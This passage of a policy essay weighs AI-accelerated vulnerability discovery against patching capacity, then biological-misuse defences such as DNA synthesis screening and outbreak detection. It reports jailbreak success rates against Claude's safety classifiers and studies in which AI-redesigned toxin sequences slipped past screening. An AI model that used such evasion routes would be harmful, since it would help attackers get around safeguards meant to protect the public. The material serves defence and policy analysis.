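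The fourfold rise therefore depends on the assumption that AI also quadruples the supply of flaws. If patching sped up while the supply stayed the same, exploits would fall sharply. In another of the paper's examples, doubling patching capacity from 100% to 200% of the arrival rate cut exploits from 6.79 to 0.29 per unit of time.

Whether the number of flaws found keeps rising depends on where they come from. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) separates old, undiscovered flaws from new ones that developers keep adding. Faster discovery can produce a surge of old flaws to fix, but only until few are left to find. After that, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many new flaws developers add. The current surge could therefore be temporary for software that rarely changes, while a company that uses AI to write much more code might face a lasting increase.

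#### When attackers attract more attackers

In the model of Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, attackers can exploit the same flaw many times before anyone patches it, and each active attacker draws in others. Defenders first have to discover the flaw, then wait for their turn in the patching queue. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both defensive rates:

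attraction rate − departure rate < discovery rate

attraction rate − departure rate < patching rate − arrival rate of new flaws

An attacker departs after exploiting the flaw. At the start of the paper's main example, the attraction rate is 0.40 and the departure rate is 0.25, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. This is below the defenders' discovery rate of 0.25 and their spare patching rate of 0.20. Each flaw is exploited 34 times on average.

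AI then doubles the rate at which attackers arrive, along with the defenders' discovery and patching rates. The attraction rate rises to 0.80 but the departure rate stays at 0.25, so the growth rate jumps to 0.55, while discovery reaches only 0.50. Patching is now easily fast enough, but defenders find flaws too slowly, so the average number of exploits has no upper limit. This happens because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and attract a huge number of attacks, not because every flaw is attacked endlessly.

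This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If attackers also finished and left twice as fast, the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. If new flaws also arrived twice as fast, every rate would have doubled and the average would return to 34. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and the average stays finite in that version. Their more robust finding is that defenders get the most from a fixed budget by balancing discovery against spare patching capacity, since the slower of the two sets the limit.

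#### Long delays and limited repair capacity

Real repair times vary more than these basic examples assume. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024 and found that very long delays were far more common than a simple random process would produce. An organisation that plans around its average repair time will therefore underestimate its exposure. The lead-time condition depends on when the last important systems are safe, which may be long after most of them are.

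When defenders cannot repair everything in time, they can still limit how far a break-in spreads. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery at eight times its normal rate. Doubling repair capacity lowered the final risk score to 0.657, while segmentation, which weakened the links between systems by 60%, lowered it only to 0.828. Combining the two lowered it to 0.623. The paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can do more than faster repair in networks with a few highly connected hubs, but the simulated network had such hubs and doubling repair capacity still reduced risk more. Faghani chose the inputs rather than measuring them in a real organisation, so the ranking could change elsewhere.

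## Preparing computer systems

By November 2, 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had fixed 629 of them, according to Anthropic (2026). Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and most modern programs depend on it. Before a flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to check it, report it, write a fix and release it, and then every user has to install the fix. AI has sped up discovery far more than any of these later steps.

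### From discovery to a released fix

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Checking those bugs still takes skilled people. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94% of those as real.

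After a flaw is confirmed, there is another delay before it is reported to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic admits that many were real flaws it lacked the capacity to report. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

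By convention, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but the deadline is hard for the maintainer to meet when dozens of reports arrive together.

Many maintainers are volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. These small teams also have to sort real flaws from worthless AI-written reports. In January 2026 the lead maintainer of curl stopped paying rewards for finding flaws, after none of the seven AI-generated reports submitted in one week described a real vulnerability (Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own*).

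By May, some maintainers were asking Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But this average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so it understates how long repairs take.

The table compares Anthropic's November figures with its May figures, which come from the company's update and a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026).

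| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic submitted about 150 reports a week and maintainers completed about 23 patches a week. The pace of patching hardly changed, from about 24 a week up to late August, when Anthropic counted 421 patches, to about 21 a week afterwards. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing queue, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

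The true backlog is probably smaller, because some unchecked reports will turn out to be false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Its records have also contained errors. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because the company had counted many duplicates.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity also doubts the high confirmation rate, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones.

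The severity gap is the most important of these criticisms because maintainers with little time need to know which flaws to fix first. The withdrawn entries are weaker evidence of false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits and refiles it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat this comparison.

Paying for repairs can speed them up a great deal, and developers with more staff have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October alone, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which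 Anthropic attributes largely to the companies fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the load on volunteer maintainers by sending them fixes as well as reports. In its Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check each flaw and test a patch before the maintainer sees either. In the first week, the team filed 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The latest totals in OpenAI's *Daybreak* are 1,885 issues found in 65 projects, 661 patches written and 458 accepted.

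Maintainers therefore accepted 69% of the patches, equal to 24% of the issues found. Anthropic's patches equal 12% of its reports. The gap is suggestive, but the two companies count different things, and the projects working with OpenAI volunteered. Maintainers may also accept a patch well before they release it to users.

### Getting the fix installed

Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 did this for about $1,000 per Firefox release. Attackers can then exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the patch. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

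Organisations were getting worse at patching known flaws even before Mythos Preview. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 handled flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median time to fully patch one was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reports. Organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024, but that the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million. The share fixed therefore fell from about 17% to 12%. AI-assisted discovery has since added to the number of flaws that need fixing. By May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing.

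Installing patches faster cannot stop every attack, because some begin before a patch exists. According to Google figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first attack on a flaw came on average 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

This average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days exploited for months could lower it considerably. Patching still matters, since almost all the activity in the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn relied on known weaknesses. But the average does mean that organisations also need some protection that works without a patch, such as keeping vulnerable systems off the internet.

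The US government has responded by focusing on the most urgent flaws. Federal agencies previously had about two weeks to fix flaws that attackers were already using, and 15 days for certain flaws in systems reachable from the internet, according to Automox, a company that sells patching software. In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut the limit to three days for the highest-risk flaws. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) lists the factors that set the deadline, including whether the flaw is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the flaw gives them control of the system.

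When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade (CyberScoop). With so few urgent flaws, a very short deadline is realistic without a large increase in staff. But an attacker with a good model could make a postponed flaw urgent overnight, so agencies have to keep checking their rankings.

### Hospitals, industrial equipment and unsupported systems

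A hospital cannot restart a machine while a patient depends on it, and a water company cannot halt its pumps for every update. Many of these devices also need a patch from the manufacturer, which may first have to test that the device still works safely. The 43-day median probably understates the delay for this equipment, though nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for hospitals or industrial plants.

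The companies that signed OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, accept that some of these systems will have to run unpatched. Where a patch would disrupt essential services, they recommend "compensating controls", which make a flaw harder to reach or less damaging without removing it. For example, a hospital could allow a scanner to communicate only with the computer that stores its images. The signatories add that someone has to verify that the controls work.

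NCSC New Zealand gives similar advice for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. It recommends taking these systems off the internet, along with old systems and administrators' login pages. The first step is to find out which systems an organisation has and which of them outsiders can reach.

AI could help with that search. In January 2026 Anthropic described an experiment with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, in using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. But engineers who learn of a weakness in a pump controller still have to wait until they can safely shut the pump down before they fix it.

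The problem is worse for equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. Flaws found in it stay unfixed, so faster discovery mostly helps attackers. In May the NCSC advised organisations to replace such systems or bring them back into support, especially where outsiders can reach them (Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*). Replacing equipment can take years of budgeting and installation, so many owners may only have time to disconnect it from the internet before open-weight models match today's best closed ones.

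Paul Chichester, a senior NCSC official, said, "We all have systems we can't patch." Asked for the single most useful thing an organisation can do, he recommended rehearsing its response to an attack (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Organisations can rehearse within weeks, and rehearsing helps whichever flaw the attacker uses.

### Who gets the best tools first

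Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). After a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. The internet services company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than it expects from human testers. Anthropic withheld most details to protect users, and its May update did not include the total number of these flaws that partners had fixed.

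Anthropic later gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos Preview (Cloud Security Alliance). Even so, only around 200 organisations could search their own systems with it during the months when almost nobody else had a comparable model, which left out most hospitals, local governments and small companies.

Those without early access still benefited when a partner fixed software they also used. A small clinic that installs the update gets the same repaired browser as a bank. But nobody else will search the clinic's own settings or custom software for weaknesses. Early access therefore matters most for weaknesses specific to one organisation, and the large partners had an advantage in finding theirs.

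Daybreak is broader but also has levels of access. In June OpenAI recommended that most approved defenders use GPT-5.5 with some restrictions lifted, and reserved its more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for those who passed stricter checks. Security companies could build the models into their products, so customers without direct access got some of the benefit. OpenAI had also set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. These partners are all wealthy, and many countries with weaker defences had no such arrangement.

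OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. The subsidy lowers the cost, but an organisation without security staff may struggle to use the tools even if they are free. The commitment also covers only six months, and many of those organisations will still be repairing their systems after that.

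The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders cannot check the companies' claims. Commenting on *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* soon after the May figures came out, he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic did publish its ledger on the same day as those figures, and the entries it added later helped Garrity find errors. The ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each reported finding, so others can later confirm that Anthropic did not change the details, but they cannot use it to judge flaws that are still secret.

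A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, raises the problem of how the UK government can use the best tools without relying on their makers in the long term. If human experts cannot match these tools, access to them becomes part of the minimum standard for defence, and the firms that own them gain influence over who can meet it.

That dependence can also extend to the government of the country where the company is based. In June the US Commerce Department ordered limits on foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide while it talked with regulators (Particle's *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Reshape Cyber Risk in Months*). A hospital that relied on either model for its defences would have lost access to it.

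Anthropic defends restricted access by saying that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough in May to release such a model safely. That was a good reason not to give everyone access, but it doesn't settle who should decide who gets it. A company that sells security tools has commercial reasons to favour large customers, even if it also tries to protect the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories of the August letter want governments to help expand trusted access faster. This would give elected authorities more say, though after the events of June other countries may not be reassured if those authorities are American.

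### What authorities now ask for

Britain's NCSC warned in May of a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). It advised organisations to install updates faster and automate this where they could. In their June 22 warning, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies urged business leaders to expose fewer systems, speed up patching, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access controls, and prepare for incidents. The agencies acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

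The August letter eventually had more than 150 signatories, according to TechInformed. They ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency second only to critical business operations, governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide access, funding and practical help. Many signatories sell security products or AI models and would gain from such spending, so the costs deserve scrutiny. But the public agencies, which have nothing to sell, had already given much the same warning.

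The NCSC's most specific advice came on December 1, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, in Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet basic government standards. It wants organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and to patch the rest within hours instead of days. If an internet-facing system is too old to scan, patch or monitor, they should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume an attacker may already be inside.

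| Demand | Who makes it | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Take unnecessary systems off the internet | Five Eyes agencies, NCSC | Old advice, now urgent |
| Patch faster | Five Eyes agencies, NCSC, letter's signatories | Old advice, but the NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours |
| Replace or disconnect unsupported systems | Five Eyes agencies, NCSC | Old advice, now urgent |
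| Rehearse responses and plan for break-ins | Five Eyes agencies, NCSC | Old advice, now urgent |
| Review risk analyses from 2025 or earlier | NCSC | New, because the agency considers them likely to be out of date |
| Give poorly funded defenders advanced AI and help using it | Letter's signatories | New, because the best tools have restricted access |

The demand to review old risk analyses could have the widest effect. Organisations often accept a risk because an attack would take rare skill or too much effort. For example, a company may have left an old server online in 2024 because only an expert could break into it. That reasoning may no longer hold, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for a median of $168. Organisations can also start a review without waiting for a supplier or a new budget.

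Patching within hours is much harder. The median organisation in Verizon's study would have to work 43 times as fast to finish in one day. The comparison is partly unfair because Verizon measured complete repair, while the NCSC's deadline covers only systems connected to the internet. An organisation can make the deadline easier to meet by first reducing the number of those systems. If it moves 90 of its 100 exposed servers behind a secure login, it has only ten to patch by the deadline.

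Installing patches quickly is risky too, since a faulty update can stop a business just as an attack can, so large organisations usually test patches first. Automatic updates make sense for most office computers and browsers. But a few hours may not be enough to test a patch for a hospital's main records system, and temporarily disconnecting that system from the internet may be safer than installing an untested fix.

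### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, because defenders can't tell as easily whether they have succeeded and can break the live systems they are protecting. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political, since someone has to answer for each risky change.

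Martin reports that Chismon still advises defenders to use AI, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising intelligence about threats for human analysts. Organisations can then judge each further step by how much of the network it reaches, how badly it could go wrong, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the AI is, and whether someone can undo the action. Blocking one suspicious laptop for ten minutes would be easier to justify than changing the rules of a company's main firewall. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents, called Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon considers the safety of autonomous defence an unsolved problem.

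The case for defenders depends on fixing flaws before release. A developer can run a model on new code before any attacker has seen it, and can test each fix on a copy that no customer depends on. If the exploit stops working and the program still passes its other tests, the developer can be fairly confident that the fix worked. Both of Chismon's objections are much weaker at this stage. One repair also protects every future user and forces attackers to find a new flaw. For this reason, Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far more secure in the long run.

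Early results from curl offer some support for the idea that repeated checking uses up the supply of flaws that models can find. Curl's maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools, and Garrity recounts that only one of Mythos Preview's five findings there was a real vulnerability. But curl is a small, unusually well-maintained program, and a stronger model may yet find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

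The long-run argument also depends on developers checking code as fast as they write it. Companies now use AI to produce much more code, and each new feature can bring new flaws. A small project with no budget for scanning could release code that an attacker examines with a better model. Cheap access for maintainers would help, as would tools that automatically check every change. OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, and that reviewers have marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. It counts another 500,000 as fixed based on automated checks, which are less reliable.

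Chismon is probably right about the next year or two, because most of the software attackers can reach is already installed and much of it will stay unpatched for weeks or longer. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* also predicts that AI will help attackers in the near term and perhaps strengthen defences later. Defenders could gain the advantage first in browsers and cloud services, whose makers can find a flaw, fix it and update most users within days. Hospital devices and factory controllers will take longest, because they may run today's code for another decade.

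## Preparing for biological misuse

A vaccine is the closest biological equivalent to a software patch, but it takes months to develop, and each person then has to agree to take it. Protection against a biological attack therefore depends on keeping dangerous help and materials from attackers, detecting an outbreak early, and slowing its spread until vaccines or treatments arrive.

### Filtering requests to AI models

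Users can sometimes get a closed model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections therefore include classifiers, which are separate programs that check the user's request and the model's answer and stop the exchange if either appears to involve help with a weapon. Staff can then review the account and close it.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated attempts to get past Claude's refusals from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, Claude refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary requests, but running it took about 24% more computation. A 4.4% success rate would not stop a persistent attacker, who would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts if the attempts were independent. Monitoring therefore matters, because repeated attempts give the developer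 more chances to notice the account.

A developer can probably add such filters to an existing model within months. The filters offer little protection on open-weight models, because users can switch them off. Developers of these models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo, though a user can still give the model the missing documents. Without any of these protections, every user would have the kind of unfiltered help that novices had in Active Site's trial.

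### Checking DNA orders

An attacker with good instructions still needs materials. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using its published genetic sequence. The DNA cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds DNA screening, so they have a stake in the subject.

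Researchers compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals far more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and around 70% of them are in the US, China and the EU.

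Screening has two parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. The software is cheap or free. Skilled staff who review unclear cases cost more, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out.

Checking customers has been the main expense, but AI could reduce it. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted one less than 2%.

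### When AI redesigned the sequences

Screening software mostly checks for resemblance to known threats. AI design tools can propose a protein with a very different sequence from a known threat that might still do the same thing, and the DNA for it may not resemble anything in the database.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues sent four DNA companies sequences for variants of a known toxin, and "virtually all" of the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) followed with a larger study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and found that thousands of variants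 escaped detection.

The researchers then worked with the software's makers to update it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The original tools had caught almost none in the first trial, but the two results aren't exactly comparable because the first trial was small and used only one toxin. Still, the original software clearly had a serious gap, and the update closed most of it.

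The danger was also partly hypothetical, because the sequences were computer predictions and nobody knew how well the resulting proteins would work. Researchers later made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, and these didn't reliably keep their function. An attacker would therefore need laboratory testing to find a design that both escaped detection and worked.

The update seems to work fairly well on shorter pieces of DNA. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four updated tools on fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

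A harder problem is a dangerous protein that doesn't even distantly resemble anything in the database. Some developers are building software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles. Google DeepMind has also tested a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. A watermark could help suppliers recognise designs from tools that use it, but an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't.

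For now, AI-assisted evasion of screening is probably a smaller problem than suppliers who don't screen, because an attacker doesn't need to disguise an order that nobody will check.

### What the law requires

Private companies developed nucleic acid screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Two decades later, neither the US nor the UK had a law requiring every supplier to screen, and the EU had only a proposal.

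Under a policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026, everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous rules, from 2024, the government mostly took suppliers' word that they screened orders.

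The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

Even this partial measure will take about 29 months from order to full effect. President Trump ordered new rules in May 2025, the White House issued them 15 months after its own deadline, and they take full effect in October 2027. The wait could grow, because NIST has to write the standards and test the screeners, and it may not get the funding those duties depend on.

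The policy still doesn't cover private buyers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close that gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them and require the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year. If Congress passed such a law in early 2027, the rules could take until early 2028, and suppliers would then need time to comply.

In the UK, screening is voluntary under DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (October 2024). By August 2026, ministers were considering changing the law to make suppliers check their customers, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

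The proposed EU Biotech Act would introduce common rules for screening and reporting, including for benchtop machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). The European Commission argues that differing national rules raise costs and weaken prevention. In mid-2026, EU ministers agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*, 2026), but the screening rules are in the main regulation, which was still a proposal.

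National rules can also influence suppliers abroad. One German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the US market could spread screening faster than diplomacy.

### Is screening useful if some suppliers refuse?

Critics of partial screening argue that an attacker will simply buy from whoever doesn't check. A simple calculation shows when they are right. Let s be the chance that a randomly chosen supplier screens the order and catches it. Let d be the chance that a blocked attempt ends the plot, because the attacker gives up or the police step in. If the attacker otherwise tries again, then:

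chance of eventual success = (1 − s) / (1 − s(1 − d))

The table assumes that suppliers who screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and that half of all blocked attempts end the plot.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from zero to 20% lowers the attacker's chances by 10 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 100% lowers them by 26. A more detailed model that Sentinel Bio built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande produces a similar pattern, with little benefit until coverage passes 50% to 60%. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

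The formula also shows why reporting matters. If d is zero, blocked attempts have no consequences, so a patient attacker eventually succeeds unless every supplier catches every order.

All of this assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. The Institute for Progress warns against publishing lists of those that do, because they show attackers which suppliers to avoid. Yet the new US policy calls for a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Researchers need to know where they may buy, so some list is hard to avoid. A law requiring every US supplier to screen would largely remove the problem within the country, because absence from the list would no longer suggest that a supplier doesn't screen.

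The Institute for Progress compares screening to hidden trackers in cars, which sharply reduced theft in some US cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because catching one habitual car thief prevents many thefts, while a biological attacker needs to succeed only once.

Other gaps remain even where suppliers screen. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that the US policy leaves out very short pieces and that an attacker could spread orders across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use. Suppliers would have to compare orders to notice a split order, and early work on a shared system has begun. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) acknowledge in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that newer techniques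 for assembling long sequences from short pieces make this more urgent. They add that agentic AI may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are updated further.

### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past every barrier, the damage depends heavily on how soon someone detects the outbreak. If infections double every five days, detecting it 30 days earlier means detecting it six doublings earlier, when 1/64 as many people have been infected.

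Infected people shed genetic material from many pathogens into sewage, often before they feel ill enough to see a doctor. Laboratories can test samples from a treatment plant that serves hundreds of thousands of people, including those without access to a clinic. The US has had a national wastewater monitoring programme since 2020. By 2024 it was sampling more than a thousand sites and cost about $125 million a year.

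Most wastewater tests look for specific pathogens, so they would miss a new one. Genetic surveillance can fill this gap by sequencing everything in a sample and looking for unfamiliar sequences that keep becoming more common. But a pathogen may make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal to find it. Adding a test for a known pathogen to an existing programme can take weeks, while building a national network that could spot unknown ones would probably take a few years. Without such a network, the first warning is likely to come from a doctor who notices a cluster of strange illnesses.

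### Masks and clean air

Protective equipment and clean air work against almost any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified, so they are most valuable in the first months of an outbreak, before anyone has a vaccine.

Respirators, masks that seal against the face and filter the air, could keep hospitals, power stations and food suppliers running. But they have to be stockpiled beforehand, because in a pandemic every country tries to buy them at once. When Covid-19 reached the US, the national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, about 290 times as many.

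Reusable respirators would make a stockpile more practical, since one can last a worker for months. If each cost $30, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, not counting replacement filters. A government could probably buy and distribute that many in one to two years.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove or inactivate airborne pathogens indoors. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus people breathe in is inversely proportional to the rate at which the air is cleaned, so tripling the rate from two to six air changes an hour cuts the dose to a third. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose), so a person with a 63% chance of infection at the lower rate would have a 28% chance at the higher one. Cleaning the air protects people less when they talk face to face, because they breathe in each other's air before it mixes with the rest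 of the room.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023, but many buildings fall short. A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars and works as soon as someone plugs it in, but refitting most schools, offices and public buildings could take a decade or more. Without masks or clean air, governments would again have to rely on lockdowns.

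### Vaccines in 100 days

Researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of cutting that time to 100 days in the next pandemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, leads much of the work and sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 plan.

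Most of the time savings have to come from work done before the outbreak. Scientists can develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses, then adapt one when a new virus appears. Regulators can agree on trial designs in advance, and manufacturers can keep factories ready. The prototypes could be harder to adapt to an engineered pathogen that differed too much from the viruses they were designed for. AI may also speed up the work, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

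Even if the goal were met, most people would still be unprotected on day 100, because vaccination only starts once a vaccine is authorised. The Covid-19 rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. In the first year, vaccines are therefore a poor substitute for masks and clean air, which are only a stopgap until people can be vaccinated.

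### Are the costs worth it?

Researchers will bear some of the burden of DNA screening. Esvelt expects the US policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. One scientist's violation can also count against the whole institution, which may push universities to be stricter than the rules require. A shared credential would help by letting researchers prove their legitimacy once instead of separately to each supplier.

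Many of those who would pay for mandatory DNA synthesis screening still support it. In June 2026, leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The DNA companies' signatures are more telling because these companies would pay for the screening, though those that already screen would also gain if their competitors had to.

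It is also unclear whether AI has changed the risk enough to set priorities by it. There is no known case of a biological weapon built with synthetic DNA, and Active Site's trial found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure. The Institute for Progress reports an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. But the benefits depend on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. If the estimate overstates them by a factor of more than 3.5, screening would cost more than it saved.

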